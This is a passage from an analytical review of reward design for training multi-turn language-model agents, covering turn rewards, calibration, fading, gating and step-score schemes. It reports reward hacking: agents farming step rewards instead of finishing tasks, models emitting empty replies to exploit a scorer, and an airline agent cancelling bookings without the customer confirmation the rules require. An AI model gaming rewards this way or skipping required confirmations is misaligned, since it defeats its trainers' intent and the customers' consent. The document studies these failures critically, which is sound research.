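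The 0.1 reward for state-changing calls was a worse choice than the 0.3 for lookups. In the refusal task from earlier, suppose two rollouts refuse to cancel and two wrongly cancel, each just before a closing message. The refusal is a message and earns 0, while the cancellation matches no reference action and earns 0.1. After normalisation, refusing has an advantage of −0.87 and cancelling has +0.87. The outcome advantages are the opposite, so the total is zero for both, and the agent learns nothing from the turn that decided the task. However, unmatched state changes were rare in the rollouts, so this mistake alone is unlikely to explain the low score.

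### Iterative Reward Calibration

Modecrua and colleagues propose setting each reward by how well the corresponding kind of turn predicts success. Their procedure, Iterative Reward Calibration, has six steps:

1. Collect rollouts with the current model and record which succeeded.
2. Compare each tool call with the reference actions and assign every turn to one of the seven classes in the reward table.
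3. For each class, calculate the correlation between its presence in a rollout and the success of that rollout. With two yes-or-no variables, this point-biserial correlation is simply the ordinary correlation coefficient.
4. If the correlation is stronger than a chosen threshold, set the reward to a constant times the correlation. Otherwise set it to zero.
5. Compute the final advantages, including the outcome, and check whether the average for each class has the intended sign.
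6. Repeat until every sign is right and the average turn reward of a rollout correlates well enough with its outcome.

For example, if a class appears in 74 of 100 successful rollouts and 26 of 100 failed ones, the correlation is 0.48. Modecrua and colleagues found that two or three rounds were enough. They do not give the threshold or the constant, or explain how to correct a wrong sign once their procedure detects it. A designer must also decide which sign is intended, so calibration still requires some intuition.

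The first round led to two changes:

| Kind of turn | Successful rollouts | Failed rollouts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4% | 1.3% | Keep 1.0 |
| Partial match | 54.2% | 45.8% | Keep 0.5 or more |
| Other read-only call | 50.1% | 50.0% | Change 0.3 to 0 |
| Other state-changing call | 1.0% | 2.6% | Change 0.1 to −0.1 |
| Error | 12.0% | 88.0% | Keep −0.1 |

The rows do not all seem to use the same measure. The figures for errors add up to 100%, as do those for partial matches, so they probably show how those turns split between successful and failed rollouts. The figures for exact matches and state changes cannot be splits of that kind and look like rates within each group. The read-only row could be either. If it is a split, read-only calls would be somewhat more typical of failures, because they split evenly while about 56% of the rollouts succeeded. Partial matches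 would not predict success either.

The state-changing row also conflicts with the earlier count. At rates of 1.0% and 2.6%, about two thirds of these calls would be in failing rollouts, not the 98.5% counted earlier.

The new rewards also don't follow the rule in step 4. Errors have by far the largest negative gap, 76 points, but get the same −0.1 as state changes, which have a gap of 1.6 points. Partial matches have about an eighth of the gap of exact matches but keep at least half the reward. The data prompted the two changes, but Modecrua and colleagues evidently chose the values by hand.

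Both changes nevertheless agree with independent evidence. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations by three stronger models on the same airline tasks. It compared the numbers of state-changing and read-only calls in each conversation with those in the reference solution. For each extra or missing state-changing call, the odds of success fell by 87% for GPT-5, 91% for Qwen3-Thinking and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. The corresponding reductions for read-only calls were 4%, 11% and 19%. Part of this difference arises because the benchmark checks the final database, which only state-changing calls can alter. The results still support giving no reward for extra lookups and penalising unexpected state changes.

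In the cancellation example, the new reward of −0.1 reverses the turn advantages. Refusing now gets +0.87 from both the turn reward and the outcome, and cancelling gets −0.87 from each.

Modecrua and colleagues also changed how they compare tool calls with reference actions, ignoring differences that don't affect a call's meaning, such as the order of its arguments or a number written as text. They report that this removed 23.5% of false positives. But these errors were presumably correct calls that the stricter comparison had rejected, since a more lenient comparison can only accept more calls.

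### The hybrid advantage

The second part of the remedy changes how training combines turn rewards with the outcome. It borrows from GTPO (Group Turn Policy Optimization), a method that Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, developed for models that solve problems by writing and running code. For rollout i at turn k, out of K turns, the hybrid advantage is:

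A(i, k) = N[r(i, k) + 0.9 r(i, k+1) + 0.9² r(i, k+2) + … + 0.9^(K−k) o(i)] + 0.3 O(i)

Here r is the raw turn reward and o is the raw outcome, either 0 or 1. N is normalisation within the group, and O is the GRPO outcome advantage, as before. Rewards count for 10% less with each turn of delay.

Unlike MT-GRPO, this formula adds up the rewards before normalising them, so a small reward stays small next to a large one. This would have protected the agent even with the original reward of 0.1 for wrongful cancellations. One turn before the end, refusing is worth 0.9 (the discounted success reward) and cancelling is worth 0.1. If N compares the four rollouts at that turn, refusing gets +0.87, plus 0.26 from the outcome term, and cancelling gets -0.87 and -0.26.

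The discount of 0.9 has less support in long conversations. Ding and colleagues chose it because it gave the best average on two mathematics benchmarks, 46.86% against 46.18% without a discount. Their rollouts had at most three turns, so the outcome always kept at least 81% of its value. At the first turn of a 40-turn conversation, it keeps less than 2%. More than 11 turns before the end, the discounted outcome is worth less than the 0.3 that a lookup originally earned. The term 0.3 O(i) partly offsets this, and setting the lookup reward to zero prevents lookups from outweighing the outcome.

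Modecrua and colleagues compared the two formulas by recalculating the advantages for the same 5,952 rollouts. The hybrid eliminated both sign errors. It also lowered the correlation between advantage and outcome from 0.836 to 0.489, and the share of turns without an update from 11% to 1.4%. By their own argument about dead turns, having fewer turns without an update should have made the dilution worse. When they trained the larger model with the hybrid formula but the original rewards, it scored 56.5%, which is 2.5 points above the first dense run but still below the untrained model.

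Training with calibrated rewards raised the larger model's score from 58.0% to 69.5% and the smaller model's from 63.8% to 66.7%. The larger model was also more consistent than after sparse-reward training, succeeding in all four conversations on 53% of tasks rather than 44%.

### Did the turn rewards cause the loss?

The paper's opening summary attributes the 14-point gap between sparse and dense rewards to misaligned advantages. Its later analysis attributes only 5% of the gap (0.7 points) to them, 25% to the diluted gradient, and 70% to a difference in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model.

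Misalignment probably deserves even less than 5%. Outcome advantages add up to zero within a group, so if successful and failed rollouts contain equally many lookups, the outcome terms cancel and the average for lookups should stay near +0.05. For that average to drop to −0.65, the outcome term would have to average −0.70. In groups with two successes and two failures, this would require about 90% of all lookups to be in failed rollouts. Failed conversations may be longer, but nine times as many lookups is implausible when no conversation can exceed 40 turns.

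The −0.65 is more likely an average over failing rollouts alone, the case Modecrua and colleagues discuss in their text. If so, it leaves out the successful rollouts, where training encouraged the same lookups. Other rows of the table are also hard to explain. Exact matches occur mostly in successful rollouts, so including the outcome should raise their average. But it stays at +1.22.

Training on the outcome alone also discourages useful lookups in failing rollouts, and adding a reward of +0.05 for a useful lookup slightly reduces this effect. Misalignment therefore cannot explain why dense rewards did worse than sparse ones.

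The learning rate is a more plausible cause, since it was three times as high in the sparse run (3 × 10⁻⁶ against 1 × 10⁻⁶). Modecrua and colleagues argue that, under greedy decoding, small increases in the probability of the right action compound over a conversation. They note that exact matches rose by 0.63 percentage points per ten training steps in the sparse run and by 0.15 in the dense run. But the sparse run lasted 60 steps and the dense run 187, so at those rates the total gains are about 3.8 and 2.8 points, which are proportionally much closer.

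A low learning rate also leaves a model near its starting point, so it does not explain a score below that of the untrained model. When Modecrua and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate for the smaller model with calibrated rewards, the model scored 62.0%, within the range of 59.1% to 66.7% that they report for the run with the lower rate. They changed other settings at the same time, and no two of their runs differed only in learning rate. No experiment therefore supports the estimated split of 70%, 25% and 5%.

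Another of their runs casts doubt on the comparison. They also trained the larger model with plain GRPO on the outcome alone, and after 480 steps it also scored 54%. Without turn rewards, the MT-GRPO formula reduces to plain GRPO. If the "sparse" run that reached 68% used only the outcome, as they write, then two runs with the same reward ended 14 points apart, and something other than the reward can evidently produce a gap that large. Training length is one possible cause, because the smaller model's sparse run peaked at about step 60 and declined markedly after step 70, and the larger model's 68% also comes from step 60.

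The gradient figures suggest a different reading. An outcome reward gives every turn in a mixed group an advantage, including lookups, so they could not have received 0% of the gradient. That figure makes sense only if the sparse reward also gave credit for matching reference actions, or if the calculation left out the outcome term. If the sparse reward did give that credit, the 68% result favors a narrow turn reward over a broad one and provides little evidence about training on outcomes alone.

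These objections weaken the dilution explanation less than the other two. Dilution follows from how MT-GRPO normalises rewards, and the lookup data give a reason to expect it, but we don't know by how many points it lowered the score.

### How much did calibration add?

The smaller model's 2.9-point gain is about six of 200 conversations. If the conversations were independent, the difference between two scores near 65% would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. Reusing the same tasks for both models makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a 2.9-point difference would still be unremarkable. The larger model's 11.5-point gain is about 2.4 of these standard errors, but most of it came with the sparse reward. Calibration added 1.5 points for the larger model, or three conversations, and 2.1 points for the smaller one, or about four.

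Four attempts at the same task also provide less information about airline requests in general than attempts at four different tasks would. GPT-5 scored 58.0%, with a standard error of 7.1 points, on one attempt at each of the 50 tasks, according to the *Tau2* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests. Repeating the tasks removes only part of that uncertainty.

Greedy decoding does not make the results repeatable either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times each on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied when the agent always took the most probable token. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks. Modecrua and colleagues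 had only 50 tasks and four runs.

The choice of model version adds to the doubt. The smaller model's 66.7% is the top of a reported range that starts below the untrained score. The same model is listed at 69.3% on airline tasks, above that range, in a separate test of transfer to other kinds of customer service. A later version reached 68.0%, but it combined calibrated rewards with the more lenient comparison of tool calls, a new prompt and longer training.

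Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity with the tasks. Modecrua and colleagues state that the training and test tasks do not overlap. But *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the second version, describes its airline tasks as checked and revised versions of the original airline tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) also describes the second version as adding telephone-support tasks to the existing ones. An agent trained on the first version has therefore probably seen close variants of many test tasks.

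Barres and colleagues also found that in 13 of 100 airline conversations the simulated customer made an error that kept the agent from completing the task. Such errors lower both models' scores at random. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-4.1, which Modecrua and colleagues list at 49.4% and Barres and colleagues at 56%. The smaller Qwen model scored above both figures before any of this training.

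### What correlation with success can miss

A necessary step can show no correlation with success. If every rollout opens the customer's booking, whether or not the rollout succeeds, opening it doesn't predict success, and calibration sets its reward to zero. That is harmless as long as the agent keeps opening bookings. If the agent starts to skip them, only the outcome reward can correct the mistake until someone repeats the calibration. The seven classes also group lookups of very different value. Opening the booking under discussion counts the same as opening one that nobody mentioned, unless the lookup is on the reference list.

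The opposite error is also possible, because the correlation pools rollouts from all tasks. Suppose agents succeed in 80 of 100 rollouts on easy tasks and 20 of 100 on hard ones. They make a particular kind of call in 90% of the easy rollouts and 10% of the hard ones, and within each set of tasks the call makes no difference to success. Across all 200 rollouts, the call appears in 74 of the 100 successes and 26 of the 100 failures. This gives the same correlation of 0.48 as the earlier example, so calibration would assign a substantial reward to a useless action. Comparing only rollouts of the same task, as GRPO already does for outcomes, would remove this source of error. Establishing that a step causes success also requires comparing what happens when the agent continues from the same point with and without that step. Some methods for learning step rewards from outcomes make this comparison.

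Modecrua and colleagues plan to automate the procedure with a method called Empirical Discriminative Gating, but they report no results for it yet. It would periodically recalculate the correlations from recent rollouts during training, so that the rewards keep up with the agent's changing behaviour. With frequent updates, the rewards would respond sooner when an agent begins to skip a necessary step. But an action that the agent has learned to take every time would lose its correlation and therefore its reward, and a mistake that the agent has stopped making would lose its penalty. Rewards and penalties could then switch on and off as the agent's habits fade and return.

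More frequent updates would not fix a faulty outcome check. Cuadron and colleagues found an airline task whose reference solution sends the customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the rules allow one only after a change or cancellation. An agent that copies this mistake earns the full turn reward and passes the outcome check, so calibration would treat the action as an excellent predictor of success. The original tasks, on which Modecrua and colleagues trained, are known to have wrong answer keys. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since made many corrections.

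Calibration also can't account for anything the check ignores. Modecrua and colleagues illustrate their agent's progress with a task in which a flattering customer wants to cancel two bookings and change a third. The untrained model took 56 turns and tried to cancel the wrong booking, while the trained one succeeded in 28. Their excerpt shows the trained agent looking up three bookings and then cancelling one without messaging the customer in between. They count removing "redundant" confirmation steps as an improvement in efficiency. The airline's rules require the customer's confirmation, but neither the turn rewards nor the final database check gives the agent credit for asking.

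## Why can step scores keep rising while fewer tasks are completed?

A turn reward can predict success well at the start of training and badly at the end, because training changes the agent's behaviour. An agent that rarely looks at its source material usually does better when it looks more, so a reward for looking predicts success at first. Once the agent looks often enough, looking more only uses up turns, but the agent is still rewarded for it. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training keeps raising the proxy reward past the point where that helps with the task.

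### When wandering pays more than finishing

In the simplest case, called farming, an agent collects a step reward repeatedly instead of completing the task. Suppose a research agent has 40 turns to answer a question. It earns 0.1 for each page it opens and 1 for a correct answer, which ends the rollout. If it needs five pages, it can answer correctly at turn 6 for a total of 1.5. If it opens a page on every turn and never answers, it earns 4.

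At any turn, a correct answer earns 1, while opening pages until the limit earns 0.1 for each turn left. Opening pages therefore earns more whenever more than ten turns remain, counting the current one. If the agent has only a 50% chance of being right, answering earns 0.5 on average, so opening pages earns more with more than five turns left.

An agent gets the highest total, 4.9, by opening 39 pages and answering on the last turn, so a perfect optimiser would still complete every task, only very slowly. But an agent in training first learns that early answers score badly. If two of four rollouts answer at turn 6 and two wander to the limit without answering, GRPO on the summed rewards gives the rollouts that answer an advantage of −0.87 and the other two +0.87. After enough of these updates the agent seldom answers, so it has few chances to learn that answering on the last turn scores highest.

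A smaller page reward helps only partly. At 0.02 per page, never answering earns 0.8, which is less than a correct answer earns. But opening 39 pages and then answering earns 1.78, compared with 1.10 for five pages and an answer, so the agent still gains by opening more pages before it answers. Discounting later rewards by 10% per turn makes the original page reward break even, since opening one more page and then answering is worth 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the same as answering now. Over 40 turns, however, that discount makes the final outcome reward worth almost nothing at the first turn. Potential-based shaping instead makes loops worthless by subtracting, as the agent returns to a state, whatever shaping reward it gained after leaving it.

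A student project at Stanford University showed farming on a small scale. A controller with about 7,000 parameters decided when a fixed code model should edit a faulty program, write tests, run them or stop. It earned a reward of 1 for stopping with all tests passed. With that reward alone, the controller solved about 74% of 29 held-out problems. The students then added eight small rewards and penalties to encourage careful checking, and all five training runs ended with a solve rate of zero, although four had reached 80% to 90% early in training. The final controllers ran tests on 31% of their steps and chose to stop on only 4%, so most attempts reached the 20-step limit. The students had already restricted the reward for running tests to the first run after each edit, but the controller could still collect other rewards.

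### An editing agent that ran out of turns

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found a similar pattern in a language-model agent that edits film trailers. They turned 49 films and their released trailers into four types of task:

- **Content Selection.** Choose which candidate shots belong in a stretch of the trailer.
- **Narrative Sequencing.** Put shuffled shots in order.
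- **Rough Cut.** Choose where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut.** Add dialogue, music and transitions, then render the result.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. Each training run had 50 updates. Each update used eight rollouts for each of 16 tasks, with at most 100 turns per rollout. The outcome score runs from 0 to 1. A program grades the first two task types against the released trailer. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades Fine Cut, and Rough Cut uses both kinds of grading.

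A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors or needless repetition. Zhao and colleagues averaged three scores per turn, normalised the average against other rollouts at the same turn position, multiplied it by 0.5 and added it to the outcome advantage. One run kept the 0.5 weight throughout. Another kept it until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30 and then trained on the outcome alone.

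| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed step reward | Faded step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Turns per rollout | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per rollout | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
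| Rollouts stopped by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

(The 0.46 follows from the other scores in its column.)

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The trained agent kept gathering evidence and often reached a limit before it committed to a result. On Content Selection it scored 0.482, about the same as selecting every candidate shot would score (0.478).

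Inspecting the footage helps up to a point. Training on the outcome alone raised the number of images the agent looked at from 32 to 84 per rollout, without any increase in tool calls. The fixed step reward raised it to 144. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have overused behaviours that had helped it early in training and so used up its turns.

Comparing rollouts at each turn can discourage the agent from finishing. This isn't farming in the strict sense, because a turn's step advantage contains only that turn's own score, so a longer rollout doesn't accumulate a larger reward. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight rollouts inspect new footage and score +1, while the eighth writes its answer file. The judge's instructions give no credit for a valid file in itself, so that turn might score 0. Its step advantage is then −2.47, or −1.24 after weighting. If the eighth rollout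 is one of four that succeed, its outcome advantage is only +0.94. The total is −0.30, so training discourages the agent from writing a correct answer.

The repetition penalty would not have prevented much of this, because it applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command and got the same output on three consecutive turns. The agent could avoid it by looking at slightly different frames.

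Fading the step reward gave the best overall score, and almost nine tenths of its lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut tasks. A single score for the whole rollout also hides the most about individual turns on these tasks. The judge marked 36% of the untrained agent's Fine Cut turns as negative, compared with 9% to 12% on the other types. Even the fixed step reward beat outcome-only training on Fine Cut. The untrained agent already took 87 turns on these tasks, so the reward had little room to lengthen its rollouts. On the other three types, the agent trained with the fixed reward took 70 to 85 turns, at least twice as many as the agent trained only on outcomes.

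Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once. They ran every test task four times, which averages out randomness in the agent's sampling but not in training. The Fine Cut gain was also measured on only 26 tasks, and the model that graded them belongs to the same Gemini family as the one that judged the turns. If both models favor the same kinds of edits, the step reward may have trained the agent to produce those edits.

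### Training the scorer on outcomes does not prevent it

The editing judge followed written instructions and wasn't trained on which turns led to good trailers. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) instead trained a scorer, AgentPRM, on actual outcomes in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. AgentPRM estimates how likely an action is to lead to success, based on what happened after that action in earlier rollouts. Training then makes the agent favour actions with high estimates. Both agent and scorer were versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

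In a run with a scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts, success reached 82% and then fell to 70% after 400 training steps, while the process reward on validation data rose throughout. According to Choudhury, this can happen because the agent moves too far from the behaviour the scorer was trained on, or because the scorer was trained on too few rollouts to generalise well. In either case, the agent finds actions that the scorer overrates, and training makes them more common.

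Choudhury also tried an ensemble, training several scorers on different parts of the data. If only one scorer had been wrong, its scores should have diverged from the others', but all of the scores rose. The scorers were trained on the same agent's rollouts, so they may well have made the same errors. Choudhury considers it an open question how to detect over-optimisation without measuring task success, which is expensive at scale.

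Retraining the scorer worked better. After each round of training, Choudhury collected 10,000 new rollouts, trained a new scorer on them and continued training from the current agent. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9% after the first round, 85.8% after the second and 88.1% after the third. A penalty kept each new agent close to the one that had produced the scorer's data, where the scorer's estimates were most reliable. Every round requires new rollouts, and each scorer still goes out of date as the agent learns from it.

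The effect does not require long rollouts or summed rewards. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model talks to simulated users and earns the average score of its replies, so extra turns do not raise its reward by themselves. Its performance on the MindEval benchmark still rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing. The model had learned habits such as asking several questions at once. In the reasoning tasks studied in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained only on step scores came close to the maximum score while their accuracy stagnated, and stylistic tricks accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

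### What different remedies pay for

Designers can gradually reduce the step reward, give it only after success, rescale it against the outcome, or count only the lowest step score. The next table applies these rules to the page-opening agent, without discounting.

| Rule | Answer after 5 pages | Open 40 pages, never answer | Open 39 pages, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all rewards | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
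| Fade the page reward to zero | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pay for pages only if the answer is right | 1.5 | 0 | 4.9 |
| For each page, score + outcome − 1 | 1.5 | −36 | 4.9 |
| Lowest page score, plus the outcome | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Under all four remedies, never answering is the agent's worst choice. But giving page rewards only after success, or rescaling them, still rewards an agent for opening 34 unnecessary pages before it answers.

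### Fading the step reward

Fading the reward eventually removes both incentives, but the designer has to decide when to fade it. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and they report no other schedule. A designer who follows them may need one failed run to learn when to fade. The old habits also persist after the reward is gone. After 20 updates without it, the editing agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes.

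Step rewards that fade too early stop guiding the agent while it still needs them. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compares several fading schedules for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. A linear fade did worst, with an average loss of 2.35 percentage points in exactly correct answers, apparently because the extra rewards faded too soon. If the agent still fails every rollout of a task when the step reward disappears, the outcome reward cannot guide training on that task.

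The developers of Kimi K2.5 also used fading, reducing its extra rewards for coordinating several agents to zero during training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The survey argues that an agent will later exploit any reward that gets it to start sub-agents early in training. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a capped reward, or a shaping term that cancels out over a loop, can help early without rewarding endless repetition. The survey found no method that automatically adjusts the weights based on each reward's variation or gradient size, so designers still set the schedule by hand.

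### Paying for steps only after success

Gating makes step rewards conditional on the outcome. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, uses this formula:

reward = 0.10 F + 0.25 C + 0.75 C × P × (1 + 0.15 A)

F stands for correct formatting, C for a correct final answer, P for how well the steps match a reference solution, and A for agreement between the last step and the answer. Because C multiplies P, steps that match the reference add nothing to the reward when the answer is wrong. If every term runs from 0 to 1, the maximum reward is 0.10 for a wrong answer and about 1.21 for a right one. The step score can therefore have a large weight without making up for a wrong answer.

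*H²R* (2026) tested the effect of the gate in mathematics. Under the strict gate, a correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the process, and a wrong one earned 0. Accuracy was 45.65% with the strict gate, 41.30% with a softer one and 39.13% with none. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers had high process scores, compared with 18.7% under the soft gate and none under the strict one. All three accuracy figures would fit a test of 46 problems, where the difference between the strict gate and no gate would be three answers, so the drop in hacking is better evidence that the gate helps than the gain in accuracy is.

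In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends the same remedy when the training reward rises and test results fall. In one example, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy dropped.

Gating removes step rewards where they are needed most. With a strict gate, a group in which every rollout fails produces no update, as with an outcome reward alone, even if some attempts were much better than others. When every rollout in a group succeeds, gated step rewards still distinguish better solutions from worse ones, which an outcome reward cannot do. Gating therefore suits an agent that already succeeds fairly often.

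The reward also needs a limit on how much the steps can earn, or the agent will take extra steps to collect more reward before it finishes. In *H²R*, process points above four add nothing to the reward. *ASTRA* (2026) instead lowers the reward for excess tool calls by combining the share of required sub-tasks solved with the number solved per tool call. An agent that solves all four sub-tasks in four calls earns 1, while one that needs 16 calls earns 0.4. Rewarding both quantities avoided the runaway tool use and the excessive caution that *ASTRA* associates with rewarding only one of them. But this reward also penalizes reasonable searches that happen to find nothing. A narrower option is a check that only subtracts reward, such as the penalty for repeated commands in *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026). An agent cannot earn anything by passing such a check many times.

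### Rescaling steps against the outcome

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, propose a rule called ReNorm for agents that answer questions by searching. A trained model scores each step from 0 to 1, and the reward for the step is:

step score + outcome − 1

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the agent also receives it separately at the end. In a successful rollout, each step keeps its score, as it would under a gate. In a failed one, a step that scored 0.9 gets −0.1 and one that scored 0.2 gets −0.8. Good steps in failed rollouts still get more than bad ones, a difference that a strict gate would hide.

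ReNorm has its own side effect on the number of steps an agent takes. If an agent succeeds with probability p and its steps score s on average, one more step that doesn't change p is worth s + p − 1. With s = 0.7 and p = 0.5, each extra step adds 0.2, so the agent gains by searching longer. If p is 0.2 and s is still 0.7, each extra step subtracts 0.1, so the agent does better to give up early. The 1 comes from assuming that step scores and outcomes both average one half, which will not hold when tasks are very hard or very easy.

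In Xu and colleagues' test on three sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 49.1% correctly with ReNorm. Adding all step scores to the outcome gave 44.6%, scaling their sum to the size of the outcome gave 43.6%, and using raw step rewards gave 38.4%. The experiment is weak evidence about farming over long tasks, because the trained agent settled on a single valid search per question. ReNorm is part of PPR, which scored lower than PPO trained only on outcomes in the comparison by Wei, Zeng and colleagues. But in Xu and colleagues' own comparison, the 7-billion-parameter version of PPR averaged 40.0%, against 38.1% for the best system trained only on outcomes.

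### Scoring a rollout by its worst step

Adding up step scores rewards an agent for producing more high-scoring steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the minimum, so repeating a good step no longer adds anything. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, and the third is a mistake. If each step's value is its own score plus all later scores, the values are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, so even the mistake gets a positive value. Under the minimum rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets −0.6, and the fourth step gets 0.

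The tests of this rule used mathematics problems, not agents that use tools. With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average test score had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. In one example, solution steps that planned scored higher than those that carried out the plan, so summing taught the model to plan without solving the problem. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved model scored 49.3, close to the 48.3 from rewarding only correct final answers.

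The minimum rule delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it. At about training step 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", which have no bad step to lower the score. The scorer read each step without knowing whether anything would follow, so it rated these replies highly. An earlier version of the method penalised responses with many steps, so the model learned to write everything as one enormous step.

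Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3, 5 points above answer-only training. About 4.5 of those points came from one of the five tests, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The mixture was also sensitive to the weight of the step scores. When Cheng and colleagues doubled these scores for another model, training collapsed at step 365, just after the model started writing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct.

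The minimum rule has another drawback for agents, because useful work often includes mistakes. An airline agent might search under the wrong name, notice the error, find the right booking and handle the request correctly. If the failed search is its worst step, that search sets the step value for every step up to and including it, and the recovery earns no step reward. The outcome reward can still credit the recovery, but an agent trained this way may learn to avoid any search that might fail.

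## How far do step scores, task success and the intended goal come apart on agent benchmarks?

An agent may score well on its steps without completing the task, and it may pass the benchmark's check without doing what the designer intended. These two gaps need separate measurements, because a better step score can close the first without narrowing the second.

### Better results from slightly worse steps

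The film-trailer agent's step scores rose while its results got worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found the opposite pattern. They trained agents on the outcome alone, and the agents completed more tasks although their individual actions were no better on average. To measure this, they used two environments in which a program can grade a single action:

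- **FrozenLake** is a grid puzzle in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The rules are fully known, so a program can calculate the exact value of each move. This is the reward the agent would get if it played perfectly from then on within its remaining turns, with a 5% discount per turn.
- **DeepCoder-MT** is a set of programming problems with up to ten turns each. The agent submits a program, sees the test results and can revise it. The score for a step is the share of unit tests that the submitted program passes.

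Zhu and colleagues compared the step scores of Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training from the same intermediate states, because two agents get into different situations and comparing their averages over whole rollouts would mislead. Half of the states came from the untrained model's rollouts and half from the trained model's. They gave both models the same state and history and averaged the scores of 16 actions from each.

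| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| States in which the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success when continuing after an error, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success when continuing after an error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Averaged over all states, the trained model's actions were no better than the untrained model's, and perhaps slightly worse. The trained model did better after errors and later in a rollout.

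Zhu and colleagues planted these errors. On FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and on DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests. An agent may find its own mistakes harder to notice than planted ones, but the result was similar for real mistakes on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests how well models use software tools. Given 191 unfinished rollouts that contained a faulty tool call, the trained model corrected the call on its next turn in 41.4% of cases and the untrained model in 27.2%.

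The two measures also diverged during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the task reward rose by 0.331 while the step score fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured the step score on 512 fixed states from the untrained model's rollouts, so part of the fall may come from states that the trained model rarely reaches. This is less of a problem for the comparison in the table, because half of its states came from the trained model.

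### How an accurate score can miss recovery

An agent that does worse on its first attempt can still succeed more often over several turns. Suppose agent A writes a correct program on the first attempt 50% of the time and has a 10% chance of fixing a faulty program on each later turn. For agent B, both chances are 40%. A does better with one turn, but with three turns A succeeds 59.5% of the time and B 78.4%. A score based on first attempts would still rank A above B, even if it graded every program correctly.

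The exact values on FrozenLake assume perfect play after the current move, but a real agent's chance of success also depends on how well it handles its own later mistakes.

The scores detect good recovery when the agent needs to recover, as the second row of the table shows, but averaging over states in which little has gone wrong hides it. A designer who monitors training with a step score should therefore separately report scores for turns that follow an error. If the score also serves as a reward, the training rollouts need to include errors and attempts to repair them.

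Accurate step scores were still useful as rewards. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the exact FrozenLake values, the agent did better over a range of turn limits, especially short ones. GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts, also helped there. On BFCL, where no exact values exist, GiGPO and PPO performed much like GRPO. With a quarter of the usual turns, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 3.0% of tasks before training, 2.5% after GRPO, 3.4% after GiGPO and 4.2% after PPO. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each proposed action from 0 to 10. They conclude that even this strong judge did not give consistently good step rewards, particularly on BFCL.

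### Training with fewer turns

If training mainly improves recovery, it should help less when the agent has no turns left in which to recover. The next table shows this pattern in the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the turns and with all of them.

| Environment and full limit | Untrained, quarter / full | GRPO, quarter / full | GRPO with varied limits, quarter / full |
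|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 30.3% / 61.6% | 28.7% / 72.4% | 37.6% / 73.5% |
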